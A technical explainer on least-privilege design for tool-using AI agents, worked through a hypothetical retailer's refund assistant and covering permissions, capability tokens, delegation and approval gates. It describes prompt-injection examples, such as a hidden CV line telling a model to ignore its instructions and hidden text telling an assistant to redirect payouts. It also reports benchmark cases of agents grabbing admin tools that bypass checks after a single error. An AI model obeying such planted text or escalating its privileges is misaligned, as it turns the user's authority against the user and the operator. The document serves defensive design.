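# Least-privilege interfaces for AI components: permissions, command validation, approval and isolation

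## What an AI component's interface is, and what least privilege asks of it

An AI component is the part of a software system whose outputs come from a model, now usually a large language model, which generates text. A model can send a payment or delete a file only if a developer lets its output trigger tools, which are ordinary functions that do things such as query a database, send an email or move money. An agent is an AI component that chooses and requests such actions over several steps to finish a task. The component's interface is everything between its request and the lasting change in the world (the effect): the functions it can request, the arguments they take, the credentials they use, and any checks that software or people make before a function runs. The interface determines how much damage the component can do when it makes a mistake or someone tricks it.

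Least privilege is the rule that a component should have only the permissions its job needs. The rule comes from work on time-shared computers in the 1970s, and its intent applies fairly well to agents. The difficulty is in specifying exactly what an agent's job is and whose permissions it is using.

### The path of a tool call

Suppose a retailer runs a payments service with five functions: look up a payment, issue a refund, change a payout account, export customer records, and close an account. A clerk there has an assistant, an agent built on a language model, that handles refunds. Refunds up to £50 go through automatically. Those above £50 and up to £500 need a supervisor, and anything larger is unavailable to the assistant. A customer paid £240 for order 4417 and now wants £180 of it back. (The retailer is hypothetical, but its refund desk is small enough to follow one request all the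 way through, and every mechanism discussed later has some work to do on order 4417.)

A clerk pastes a customer's message into an AI assistant and tells it to handle the refund. The harness, ordinary software between the clerk and the model, passes text to the model and runs the function calls it returns. The harness also gives the model a list of available functions, each with a name, a description and a schema (a formal statement of the arguments the function takes). According to OpenAI's *Function calling* guide, these definitions go into the system message, the developer's own text in the model's input, so the model receives the list as text.

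The model's reply is a tool call: a structured request that names the refund function and gives order 4417 and £180 as its arguments. No money has moved yet, because the model can only request an action and other code has to carry it out, as Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains. The harness extracts the arguments and contacts the payments service, attaching a credential, which might be the clerk's own login or a service account that the whole refund desk shares. The service pays out £180 and returns a result. The harness adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again, and the loop continues until the model replies without a tool call.

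Nothing in that bare loop applies the £50 rule. If the rule exists only as a sentence in the model's instructions, the service will pay any amount requested with a valid credential.

The harness is a natural place to check calls to tools that the application runs itself, because those calls pass through it before they run. Some other tools, such as web search and code execution, run on Anthropic's servers, and the application usually sees calls to them only after they have finished. A check in the harness would then come too late, so the developer's main decision is whether to enable the tool.

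Many tools reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (2026), an open standard for connecting models to outside functions. Its specification describes tools as model-controlled, so the model can discover and call them without a person picking each one. It recommends but does not require that a person always be able to deny a call (the wording is "SHOULD", while the same page uses "MUST" for a server's duty to declare that it offers tools), and each application's developers can decide how to involve the person. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review preprint by Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), cites a count of 177,436 tools that appeared in public repositories for the protocol between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share that take actions.

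### Saltzer and Schroeder's principles

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for controlling what programs can reach. They wrote that nobody knew how to build a system without flaws, and offered the principles as a way to make flaws fewer and less serious. Of these, least privilege, complete mediation and fail-safe defaults matter most for agents.

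Least privilege means that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The main reason is to limit the damage from an accident or error to what the program could access. It also makes misuse easier to investigate, because fewer programs held the misused privilege and need an audit. "The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" describes an airline whose reservation agents can make and cancel bookings for passengers they can name, but can't print the list of everyone who holds a reservation. If the police want that list, the request has to go to the right level of management. An AI assistant that handles refunds is in much the same position. Its job includes looking up a single payment but not exporting the customer records, even though both only involve reading data.

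Complete mediation means that software checks every access to every object for authority. The system therefore needs a reliable way to identify the source of each request, and the checks have to cover start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal running. Saltzer and Schroeder were also suspicious of any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. The same suspicion applies to a supervisor's approval, which is also a remembered result.

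Under fail-safe defaults, a system denies any request that no rule permits. This makes omissions in the policy easier to notice. If someone writing an allow-list forgets an entry, a legitimate request fails, somebody complains and the list gets fixed. A forgotten entry in a block-list lets through a request that should have failed, and in normal use nobody notices. The drawback of denying by default is false denials, where the system refuses actions that the policy's author would have wanted to allow.

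Two more of the eight principles apply to the refund desk. The first, named separation of privilege in 1975, is to require two keys held by different people, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust can open the lock. This is the case for requiring a supervisor to approve refunds above £50. (The similar term "privilege separation" now means dividing a program so that the part exposed to untrusted input lacks the power to act.) The second, economy of mechanism, is to keep the protective code small, because a flaw that opens an extra path doesn't show up in ordinary use and someone has to find it by reading the code line by line. A language model is especially hard to inspect this way, which is one good reason to put the check outside the model, at an enforcement point, where ordinary software compares each request with a written policy before the request runs.

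Saltzer and Schroeder thought these principles served best as warnings rather than absolute rules. In their view, a violation marks a part of the design to review carefully.

### The compiler that overwrote the bills

A program with few privileges can still misuse the ones it has. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) illustrates this with a story, which Hardy calls nearly true, from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler was in a directory named SYSX, and users could give it the name of a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in SYSX, so the staff gave it permission to write to files in that directory, which also held the billing records. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler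 had permission to write to SYSX, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy finds a problem with each obvious fix. The compiler can't refuse to write to other directories, because sending output there is useful. It can't refuse to write to anything in SYSX either, because some users are allowed to write there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but then someone would have to revise the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. In his view, the underlying fault was that the compiler had authority from two sources, its licence and the user who ran it, and had no way to state which one it was using for each file.

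In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) use the term ambient authority for permission that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". They compare it to a world where doors have no keys and open for anyone entitled to go through. When a program opens a file on a Unix system, for example, it gives a name but presents no credential, and the request succeeds or fails.

The compiler in Hardy's story needed to write to one file but had permission to write to a whole directory. A narrower permission would have protected the billing file. But Hardy remarks in passing that the statistics file needs protection too, and the compiler must be able to write to that file to do its job. A user who named it as the debugging file would still have destroyed the statistics, even with every permission at its minimum. Least privilege therefore limits the damage a confused deputy can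 do but doesn't prevent the confusion.

Hardy's remedy is the capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies a resource and authorises its holder to use it. The user gives the compiler a token for the output file instead of just its name, so a user without a token for the billing file cannot direct the compiler to write to it. But Miller and colleagues warn that a program that holds several tokens and tries each until one works can end up with the same confused-deputy problem.

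The same accident could easily happen at the refund desk. If the harness holds a service account that can refund any order, the model can copy an order number from the customer's message into a call, and the service will receive a valid credential. Nothing checks whether the customer has any connection to that order. OpenAI's guide recommends leaving the order number out of the function's arguments when the application already knows it, and having code fill it in. The guide's stated reason is to simplify the model's task, but the change also means the assistant can refund only the order on the clerk's screen, because the model has no way to specify another.

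### When the deputy is a language model

Hardy's compiler at least kept its own program separate from the file names that users typed, whereas a language model receives its instructions and data in one stream. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains the problem clearly. SQL injection is an older attack in which text from a web form runs as a database command. Engineers can fix it with parameterised queries, which specify the command in advance so that nothing in the user's text can become one. A language model has no equivalent way to separate instructions from data, because it processes everything as a sequence of tokens (fragments of text) and predicts the next.

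David C's example is a recruiting system in which a model scores CVs, and one candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application. This is prompt injection, in which text that a model reads causes it to follow instructions its user did not give. David C accepts that developers can make it harder by marking untrusted passages or training models to rank instructions above data. He doubts that anyone will ever prevent it completely, and he calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy".

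Part of the difficulty is that users often want an agent to pick up new instructions while it works. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, imagine an agent asked to summarise an issue on GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The issue depends on a second one, so a helpful agent reads that too. An attacker relies on the same flexibility. They argue that legitimate and malicious instructions differ in where they come from and how far they change the task, but current agents have no dependable record of an instruction's source.

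An agent's task may also change with each message, whereas a phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can declare its permissions once. To comment on GitLab issue 745, an agent needs write access to one comment box. If the user's next message asks for a summary of the issue, the agent should lose that write access, and a person or program has to work out the new permissions while untrusted text from the web page is still in the model's input. Christodorescu and colleagues treat this as an open research problem. The refund assistant is an easier case than a general-purpose agent because its work is narrow enough for a person to write the policy beforehand.

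Relying on a model to enforce its own limits has been compared to memory protection that only works with some probability. If a gatekeeper rules correctly on 99% of requests, an attacker can search for inputs in the 1% it gets wrong.

Least privilege also depends on whose authority a call uses. In security writing, a principal is a person, organisation or program to which someone can grant authority. Surapani and colleagues point out that a single tool call may involve four distinct parties: a user who asked for the task, an actor that chose the action, a runtime that holds the credential and a service that receives the request. At the refund desk, the clerk asked for the refund, the model chose the function and the amount, and the harness holds the service account. The customer has none of these roles, but the customer's message influenced the model's choice. The credential proves to the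 payments service that the harness is calling (authentication), but not that this clerk had the authority to order this refund (authorisation). Formal models of roles and delegation try to answer the authorisation question. Surapani and colleagues also describe prompt injection in terms of authority, as a way for untrusted text to borrow the user's. They want a check at every tool call because a broad credential from the start of the session can't establish whether each call is authorised.

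### Mistake, overreach and prompt injection

The interface has to cope with three threats. The simplest is a mistake, such as the model getting the order number wrong and requesting a refund on order 4471. The second is overreach, where an agent does more than its task called for without any attacker involved. For example, if the refund fails, the assistant might try to help by changing the payout account to one it found in an old message. The third is prompt injection, where the customer's message contains an instruction to change the payout account, hidden in white text on a white background.

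These can look the same to the payments service, which in each case receives a well-formed call with a valid credential. That makes the cause hard to diagnose, but a rule that the assistant can't change payout accounts works whatever the cause. David C recommends deterministic safeguards of this kind, which don't depend on a language model's judgement. To estimate the risk, he suggests assuming that an attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call. If the owner can't accept the risk that remains after the safeguards, a language model may be the wrong choice for the job.

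Someone could still send a message that talks the refund assistant into paying £45 that nobody is owed, because the amount is below the retailer's £50 limit for automatic refunds. By setting that limit, the retailer has accepted some losses of this kind.

Working products have violated these principles. Christodorescu and colleagues examine eleven real attacks on agents and mark which principles each one violated, though eleven case studies can't show how common each failure is. They mark the theft of data through Microsoft's Copilot as a violation of both least privilege and complete mediation, and a leak of secrets from the coding agent Devin as a violation of least privilege. For an attack on ChatGPT Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, they mark the human as a weak link, which is a caution for any design that relies on human approval.

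### The order of the checks

Two protections work on the system around the request. One separates the part that reads customers' messages from the part that can issue refunds, and the other isolates the interface so that the agent has no route around it. The request itself, £180 on order 4417, meets the checks in this order:

1. The harness compares the function with the list that the developer gave the assistant. Issuing a refund is on it.
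2. The enforcement point establishes whose authority the request draws on, and whether that grant covers a refund of this size on this order.
3. Ordinary code validates the arguments: order 4417 exists, the customer paid £240 for it, and £180 is no more than the sum still refundable.
4. The amount is above £50 and within £500, so the request waits at an approval gate until a supervisor decides.
5. Just before the refund runs, code confirms that the supervisor's approval still stands and that it covers this order, this amount and this recipient.
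6. The payments service sends the money, and from then on the retailer can only ask for it back.

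## Choosing which functions to expose

The first check on order 4417 compares the function the model tried to call with a list the developer wrote. This list is the easiest place to limit the assistant, since a function it can't call needs no spending limit, approval rule or argument check. But a careless developer can easily include too much. The payments service can export customer records, for example, so connecting the assistant to the whole service also gives it the export function.

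### What it takes to justify a function

The existence of an export function shows only that somebody, perhaps the retailer's auditors, once had a use for it. The refund assistant should get it only if some task in its job needs an export and a principal entitled to order exports has granted it that power for this job. Either condition can fail without the other. The retailer's data protection officer might be able to authorise an export, but no refund needs one. A customer may well be owed a £700 refund, but the clerk has no authority to pay it and so cannot delegate that authority to the assistant.

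Permissions can also differ between the people involved. Surapani and colleagues distinguish the user who asks for a task from the organisation that deploys the agent. A user might request something the organisation forbids, or might have no right to use a tool it offers. If a trainee who may only look up payments shares the assistant with senior clerks, one function list for the whole desk gives the trainee too much access.

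Exposing a function that the task doesn't require can do harm, because the model may call it by mistake or after reading text from an attacker. For this reason, *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) treats every visible tool as temporary authority. In its example, an agent that has to summarise an email has no need to send, forward or delete anything. If those functions are available while it reads a hostile message, the defence depends entirely on the model refusing to use them.

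OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of common software security risks, calls the general problem excessive agency. Its 2025 list for applications built on language models gives three causes: too much functionality, too many permissions and too much autonomy. The refund assistant would have too much functionality if it could call the export function. It would have too many permissions if the look-up function, which only reads, ran on a service account that can also write. It would have too much autonomy if it could issue a £400 refund without a supervisor's approval.

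The exposed export function and the service account's permissions need separate fixes. Removing the export from the list of available functions doesn't change what the account can do, so anything else that can use the account can still reach the customer records.

Functions have to be removed from the harness as well as from the text that the model reads, because models sometimes request functions they weren't offered. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, did so in 96 of 544 test scenarios. If the harness passes along any function name that the payments service recognises, shortening the list doesn't prevent the model from calling the removed functions.

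### From five functions to two

To do its job, the refund assistant has to look up a payment and issue a refund. The other three functions can go.

If the assistant has no function for changing the payout account, neither a planted instruction nor its own overreach can redirect the money. Removing the function that closes accounts protects against misreadings. A customer who writes "just close this, I'm done" probably means the complaint, and a model that takes it to mean the account can't close it.

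Removing the export function prevents the loss of every customer's records in one call, but an agent could still call the look-up function thousands of times. Surapani and colleagues list limiting the combined effect of many permitted calls among the field's main unsolved problems. At the refund desk, letting the look-up function read only the order on the clerk's screen would partly solve this.

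These removals may not change how often an attack succeeds, but they change what a successful attack can do. *What Can One Bad Tool Call Destroy?* reports a pilot with 80 scenarios in which two agents had the same attack success rate, 20%, but damage scores that differed by a factor of 89. The pilot is too small to show how common such gaps are, but it does show that success rate alone is a poor guide to how much exposing fewer functions helps.

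The developer can narrow the two remaining functions as well. The harness can make the refund function available only when a clerk has a case open, so the assistant can't issue refunds overnight. The application supplies the order number, so the model proposes only an amount and a reason. The look-up function can return the sum paid, the date and the amount still refundable, but leave out the customer's address and phone number so that the model never receives them and can't leak them.

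Narrowing the set of functions also matters when the assistant delegates part of its work to another agent. An agent that translates a message from French needs the message but neither of the payment functions. In Surapani and colleagues' account of a well-formed system, authority can only shrink as it passes from one agent to the next.

*The Perils of Agency* (2026) examines how developers handle risks in agent products. Nine of its 35 participants controlled both the data that agents could access and the tools they could call. Some restricted combinations of tools to keep sensitive data out of services where it didn't belong. One had replaced a fully adaptable agent with a predefined workflow.

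### The case for a longer list

The best argument for a broad set of tools is that nobody can foresee every task. If the customer on order 4417 has closed the bank account behind the original card, an assistant that could change the payout account might solve the problem in a minute. An assistant without that function has to hand the case to a person. If this happens in every unusual case, a short list of functions may create a lot of work for staff. People use agents partly because agents can handle requests that no programmer anticipated, and each function a developer removes reduces that ability.

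Restricting an agent's tools can reduce the share of tasks it completes. In *AgenTRIM*, Betser, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested several defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, banking, travel and messaging tasks while attackers plant instructions in the material the agents read. One defence, the tool filter, has the model choose at the start of each task which tools it will need, and removes the rest. Without any attack, the undefended agent completed 71.1% of tasks and the filtered agent 62.8%. Completion fell most on messaging tasks, from 80.8% to 66.2%, but rose slightly on travel tasks. The filter also reduced the success rate of a common prompt injection from 24.3% to 4.6%.

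The argument's weight depends on the job. The clerk next to the refund assistant can handle the closed bank account personally, so a false denial takes only a few minutes to resolve, and the retailer can add the function later if it's needed. A general-purpose assistant that works unsupervised for hours is a harder case, because its developer can't list its tasks in advance and there may be nobody around to take over. For that kind of agent, it makes sense to keep a long list of tools but vary which ones are available at each moment.

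### Filtering at each step

AgenTRIM, a system from Fujitsu Research, does this in two stages. Before deployment, it identifies the agent's tools by reading the agent's code, running the agent with requests designed to trigger each tool, and checking the logs to see which ones ran. Across 500 test agents with tools drawn from a pool of 20, this found 99.7% of the tools and listed none that didn't exist. It did much worse when information from the code was incomplete. When Betser and colleagues deleted ten of the 20 tools from the starting list, an extra search step recovered only about a fifth of them. Providing a list of the tools the staff knew about helped far more.

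The system then labels each tool. By default, a tool that makes lasting changes outside the agent is high-risk and a tool that only reads is low-risk. While the agent works, AgenTRIM looks at the calls that the agent proposes at each step and applies a simple rule:

- If every proposed tool is low-risk, all the low-risk tools stay available.
- If every proposed tool is high-risk, only the proposed tools are available.
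- If the agent proposes a mixture, only the low-risk tools are available, and the high-risk calls have to wait for a later step.

A second model, the judge, then approves or rejects each high-risk call. It sees only a short summary of the task's progress, not the first agent's reasoning. Another component writes this summary from the user's request, the calls so far and their results.

On AgentDojo, with the 2024 model GPT-4o as the agent, AgenTRIM reduced the success rate of the same prompt injection from 24.3% to 2.3%. Task completion without an attack rose from 71.1% to 77.1%. With Llama-3.3-70B, an open model that was much easier to attack, the injection's success rate fell from 49.2% to 4.3%. AgenTRIM took about 1.85 times as long to run and cost twice as much.

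This design is only loosely "least privilege". If the agent proposes a single high-risk call, the second rule makes that tool available, whatever the user asked for. The filter then blocks nothing, and the judge, a language model, decides alone. The judge's summary also draws on tool results, so a planted instruction can reach the judge at least indirectly. The results suggest that this route is hard to exploit with the attacks in AgentDojo, but attackers who know the design could target the summary.

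The gain in completed tasks probably comes from keeping the agent focused on the task, and narrowing the tools may contribute little to it. A much simpler defence in the same comparison, which just repeats the user's request, raised completion to 78.5%. Betser and colleagues also found that completion dropped significantly when they removed the progress summary.

Most of the attacks that still worked exploited the distinction between reading data and changing it. One attack planted an instruction to visit a particular website. Fetching a web page is a low-risk action under the default labels, so the call never went to the judge, and the attack worked about half the time in the 21 tasks where it appeared. The same default would be a bad fit for the payments service, where exporting every customer's records is technically a read. Betser and colleagues recognise that retrieval can be high-risk,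 for instance with medical records, and leave each organisation to set its own labels.

Labelling everything high-risk is not a good solution, however. The agent completed far fewer tasks when everything was labelled this way, and increasing the share of high-risk labels reduced both attacks and completed tasks.

### Waiting until the plan needs the tool

Iyer and Babu propose a stricter test, which they call risk-aware causal gating. Their software works out which tool the task needs next, rather than starting from what the agent proposes. Each tool has a contract listing the facts that must hold before it can run, the facts it makes true, its level of risk and the authorisation facts it requires. The refund function's contract might require that the assistant has found the payment and, for a sum like £180, that a supervisor has approved the refund.

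The software searches for the cheapest sequence of tools that leads from the current facts to the goal. The score of a path π is

score(π) = Σ cᵢ + λ Σ risk(ρᵢ),

where cᵢ is the cost of each step (one, in the experiments), ρᵢ is its risk level, and λ sets how much the operator cares about risk. Low, medium and high risk count as 0, 1 and 4. With the default λ of 2, a high-risk step adds 8 to the score, so the software prefers a path without one even if that path is up to seven steps longer.

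The agent then sees only the next tool or tools on the chosen path, except any medium- or high-risk tool whose authorisation facts are missing. If no tools remain, the software offers the lowest-risk tool that could supply a missing fact, such as a confirmation step. If no trusted tool can supply it, the software stops and calls in a person. At the refund desk, the refund function would appear only after the supervisor had approved, and the export function would never appear because it isn't on any path to a refund.

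Iyer and Babu tested this on a simulated set of 100 tools with 182 tasks. They designed 80 of the tasks so that a dangerous tool looked useful too early. They first used a scripted agent that obeys any planted instruction if the tool it calls for is visible. Every attack worked when all the tools were visible. Every attack also worked when the agent saw only the ten tools that best matched the request, which is a reason not to treat a search for relevant tools as a security measure. Showing only the next necessary tool, without regard to risk, reduced the attack success rate to 25%. Adding the authorisation check reduced it to zero, and the agent still completed every task.

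They then repeated the last two conditions with seven real models, and all seven gave the same result, 25% without the authorisation check and zero with it. The benchmark's design largely explains this agreement, so it is weaker confirmation than it may seem. The 25% is the share of the 80 tasks in which the unchecked method shows a dangerous tool too early. The harness also forced a tool call where the model's provider allowed it, so the models may have had little to choose from. The experiment does establish the logic of the method, which is that an agent can't call a tool that the harness won't run.

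That logic depends on who can set the authorisation facts. When Iyer and Babu let the planted text write those facts, attacks again succeeded 25% of the time. Some of the benchmark's gates also look weak for real use. It counts reading an email as establishing approval to delete it, and a retailer would want stronger approval before money moves. Once a tool is available, the method does not check for a wrong amount or recipient.

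The risk setting also affects ordinary work. With λ at 0.5, the software kept choosing short paths through dangerous tools, which the authorisation check then blocked, and half of the tasks that needed an authorised action failed. Lowering λ to reduce interruptions would therefore increase them. Somebody also has to write a correct contract for every tool, which is manageable for two payment functions but a large job for a general-purpose agent. Iyer and Babu wrote the tasks, risk labels and attacks themselves, and they name the lack of testing on an independent benchmark as the main gap in their evidence.

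### Whether the model can limit itself

These restrictions would matter less if agents reliably chose the weakest tool that does the job. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether they do. Its benchmark, ToolPrivBench, has 544 simulated scenarios in areas such as databases, healthcare and education. Each offers six tools, any of which can complete the task. Three are ordinary tools, and three are stronger ones that use administrator rights, skip checks, expose more data, or make broader or longer-lasting changes than necessary. There is no attacker. The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error, and a second call succeeds.

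In one scenario, a user asked for a student to be enrolled in a biology course. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, called the ordinary enrolment function and received a message saying that the service was temporarily unreachable and to retry. Without retrying, the model called an administrative function that forces the enrolment through, bypassing the usual constraints.

Yang and colleagues counted how often an agent used a stronger tool while an ordinary one remained untried. Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30% of scenarios, and Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, at 64.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. GPT-5.2 used stronger tools mostly after ordinary ones had failed. It used one immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in another 13, and after trying two in 35.

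General safety training didn't stop agents from using unnecessarily strong tools. Yang and colleagues trained two small models to refuse harmful requests. The training worked as intended on those requests, and one model's harm score fell from 41.9% to 6.7%. But the same model's use of unnecessarily strong tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%, and the other model's fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. This makes sense, since enrolling a student is a harmless request, so the models have no reason to refuse it.

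An instruction to use the least privilege necessary helped, though less once the ordinary tools began to fail. Training the models to avoid the problem was the most effective remedy in the study. They first learned from about 2,000 worked examples and then practised with rewards: 1 for finishing with ordinary tools alone, 0.3 for using a stronger tool after trying all the ordinary ones, and −1 for using it sooner. After training, Qwen3-8B chose a stronger tool too early in 27.0% of scenarios, and a version of Qwen3-4B that reasons at length before acting did so in 18.9%. Their scores on general tests barely changed. The practice scenarios didn't overlap with the test, but they followed the same pattern of one failure and then success, so the models may partly have learned that a retry always works, whereas real services are less predictable.

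In October 2026, Parkinson and colleagues tested a simpler method on eight models, using the same 544 scenarios. They added a short label to each tool's description, giving its type of privilege (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. They compared this label with Yang and colleagues' least-privilege instruction, with the label and instruction combined, and with an unrelated label about response times. The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which a model used a stronger tool too early, followed by the percentage it finished without using a stronger tool.

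| Model | Too early: no help | Labels | Instruction | Both | Finished safely: no help | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6 | 40.6 | 29.8 | 16.2 | 6.4 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 63.4 | 48.0 | 21.3 | 6.8 | 11.8 | 31.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9 | 3.9 | 7.9 | 2.0 | 69.1 | 51.8 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6 | 5.7 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 3.9 | 30.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0 | 5.5 | 3.9 | 1.7 | 5.5 | 30.7 |
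| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4 | 19.1 | 9.9 | 2.9 | 18.8 | 51.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 50.9 | 65.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 11.9 | 20.0 |

The "too early" columns make agents look more restrained than they are, because the measure stops counting once the agent has tried each ordinary tool once, even though a second try would have worked. Kimi K2.5, which scored 18.0% on this measure without help, used a stronger tool at some point in 87.3% of scenarios. The original benchmark uses the same measure, so its rates also understate how often agents end up with more power than they need.

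On most models, labels alone mainly delayed the switch to a stronger tool. For example, when Qwen3.5-397B attempted to publish an article with no help, it tried one ordinary tool, got an error and used a stronger one. With labels, it tried all three ordinary tools, got three errors and used the same stronger one. With labels and an instruction to retry at the same level of privilege, it retried the first tool, which worked. The instruction seems to matter more than the labels.

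The content of the labels mattered, because the response-time labels didn't reduce early use of stronger tools on any model. On DeepSeek-v3.2 they increased it by 12.1 percentage points, partly because the model then abandoned fewer tasks without calling any tool. But the experiment is close to a best case, because the costs perfectly separated the ordinary tools from the stronger ones in every scenario, which real labels won't always do. Models also kept following the labels when 30% of the costs were random. Labels can therefore still work with some careless errors, but an outside tool provider could exploit this by describing a powerful tool as a modest one.

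Completion rates also need careful interpretation. Llama-3.1-8B chose fewer strong tools with labels, but its completion rate fell from 82.0% to 45.2%, mostly because it started calling tools that didn't exist. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed only 19.9% of scenarios without help. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, got three errors, then stopped and reported the failure, often adding that it had deliberately avoided the stronger tools. The benchmark counts this as unfinished, but at a refund desk it would be reasonable, if slightly overcautious, because the clerk can retry the request.

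Even with both the instruction and the labels, Qwen3.5-397B used a stronger tool at some point in 39.3% of scenarios. None of those scenarios required the stronger tools, so a developer who knew the task could have left them out. The refund assistant's developer does know the task, so the assistant has no payout account function to fall back on. If the payments service times out on order 4417, the assistant can retry the refund or tell the clerk that the refund failed.

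## Roles, scopes and delegated authority

The refund assistant now has only two functions, looking up a payment and issuing a refund. When it requests a £180 refund on order 4417, the enforcement point must check whether this clerk, acting through this assistant, is authorised to issue it. That check requires a record of who may do what to which orders. Security engineers usually write this record in terms of roles, attributes or capabilities.

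### Roles, attributes and capabilities

Role-based access control groups permissions by job. The standard model has four sets: users U, roles R, permissions P (each an operation on an object) and sessions S. The relation UA ⊆ U × R records which users hold which roles, and PA ⊆ P × R records which permissions belong to each role. Each session s belongs to one user and activates some of that user's roles:

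roles(s) ⊆ {r : (user(s), r) ∈ UA}

The session then has every permission that belongs to its active roles:

permissions(s) = {p : (p, r) ∈ PA for some r ∈ roles(s)}

Sessions let people work with less than their full authority. A clerk who also manages stock can open a session with only the clerk role. A "user" in this model can be a program, so the retailer can create a user for the assistant and give it a role with two permissions, which an auditor can check in a minute. But roles are a clumsy way to grant access to individual objects. To allow refunds on order 4417 and nothing else, the retailer would need a role for that order and another role for the next customer's order.

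Attribute-based access control uses rules about the requester, the object, the action and the circumstances. For example, a rule could allow a refund if the requester is the refund assistant, the order belongs to a case the clerk has open, and the shop is open for business. This one rule covers every order, but each attribute needs a trustworthy source. If the model fills in the field that identifies the open case, anyone who can manipulate the model can satisfy the rule.

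The retailer's application could give the harness a capability, the kind of token Hardy proposed for the compiler, that permits only a refund on order 4417. Capabilities suit delegation, since a holder can pass on a token or a weaker version of it, but they are harder to revoke because someone has to know where the copies went. The token should stay in the harness, because a model that can read it could repeat it in a message.

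The retailer can combine the three, using a role to limit what the assistant may ever do, attribute rules to limit it to the open case, and a short-lived token to carry the resulting permission to the payments service.

### Why the agent needs its own identity

The quickest way to set up an agent is to let it use its owner's login, which gives it everything the owner can do. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant connected to GitHub with an older type of access token. The token gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the user can access. To summarize the open issues in one repository, the assistant needs two read-only tools on that repository. The paper cites a reported attack in which an instruction planted in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories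 and publish their contents. A token limited to reading one repository would have prevented it.

If the assistant signs in as the clerk, the payments service also can't record whether the clerk typed a refund or the model requested it. Microsoft recommends giving each agent a dedicated identity, a named human owner and a written purpose. It warns against sharing one secret among several agents, because the retailer then couldn't disable one misbehaving agent without disabling the rest. Microsoft also suggests designing roles around small tasks, such as drafting a ticket, rather than around departments. This vendor guidance isn't backed by measurements, but the argument about accountability doesn't depend on them.

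### The intersection rule

Once the assistant has its own identity, the enforcement point has three limits to apply. The effective permission is what remains when all of them hold:

effective permission = user's rights ∩ agent's role ∩ task's scope

The task's scope is the set of operations and objects it needs, for as long as it needs them. Suppose the clerk can look up and refund any order, change payout accounts and close accounts, but cannot export customer records. The table shows how the rule applies to order 4417, for which the customer paid £240.

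| Operation | Clerk's rights | Assistant's role | Task's scope | Effective permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a payment | Any order | Any order in an open case | Order 4417 | Order 4417 |
| Issue a refund | Any order, up to £500 | Any order in an open case, up to £500 | Order 4417, up to £240 | Order 4417, up to £240 |
| Change a payout account | Yes | No | No | No |
| Export customer records | No | No | No | No |
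| Close an account | Yes | No | No | No |

The intersection of several limits on an amount is the lowest limit. All the conditions also apply, so the £180 refund still needs a supervisor's approval because it is above £50.

If a trainee who can only look up payments opens the case, the assistant can't issue refunds, because the trainee can't delegate a right they don't have. If the retailer's data protection officer opens it, the assistant can't export the customer records, even though the officer can. And if the application mistakenly includes the payout account in the task's scope, the assistant's role still excludes it.

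The rule works only if the enforcement point can identify the user. If every call arrives under the refund desk's shared service account, the software has to give the trainee the whole desk's rights. The AWS guidance *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* therefore recommends passing the user's identity with each call, so that the receiving service can apply the user's limits even when the agent's own role allows more.

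### Tokens that record both identities

OAuth is an open standard that lets an application use someone's account on a service without learning their password. The user consents, and an authorisation server gives the application a token with limited access. An extension by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *RFC 8693*, lets a program exchange one token for another that suits the next service in the chain. At the refund desk, the exchange could go like this:

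1. The harness sends the authorisation server the clerk's token as the subject token, which identifies the person the request is for.
2. It sends the assistant's own token as the actor token, which identifies who will be acting.
3. It names the payments service as the target and asks for permission to issue refunds.
4. The server checks both tokens against its policy and returns a new one, with the clerk as its subject and the assistant in a field called "act".

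The payments service can now look up both parties' rights and log both names. Jones and colleagues call this delegation. They contrast it with impersonation, in which the new token identifies only the clerk and the service can't detect the assistant. RFC 8693 permits either. The actor token is optional, and the authorisation server decides whether to record both identities, so a retailer that adopts the standard still has to configure the server to record them. McGuinness (2026) says the "act" field also lacks a consistent format across token types, and proposes one in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, an individual's draft.

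An ordinary OAuth scope is a short label such as "refunds.write", which covers every refund the service can make. RFC 9396, a later extension for rich authorisation requests, replaces the label with a structured description. The description has a field for the type of access and optional fields for the action, the service's location and the object's identifier, plus any that the service defines, such as an amount. The harness could request a token that allows only a refund of up to £180 on order 4417. These limits work only if the payments service checks each call against them.

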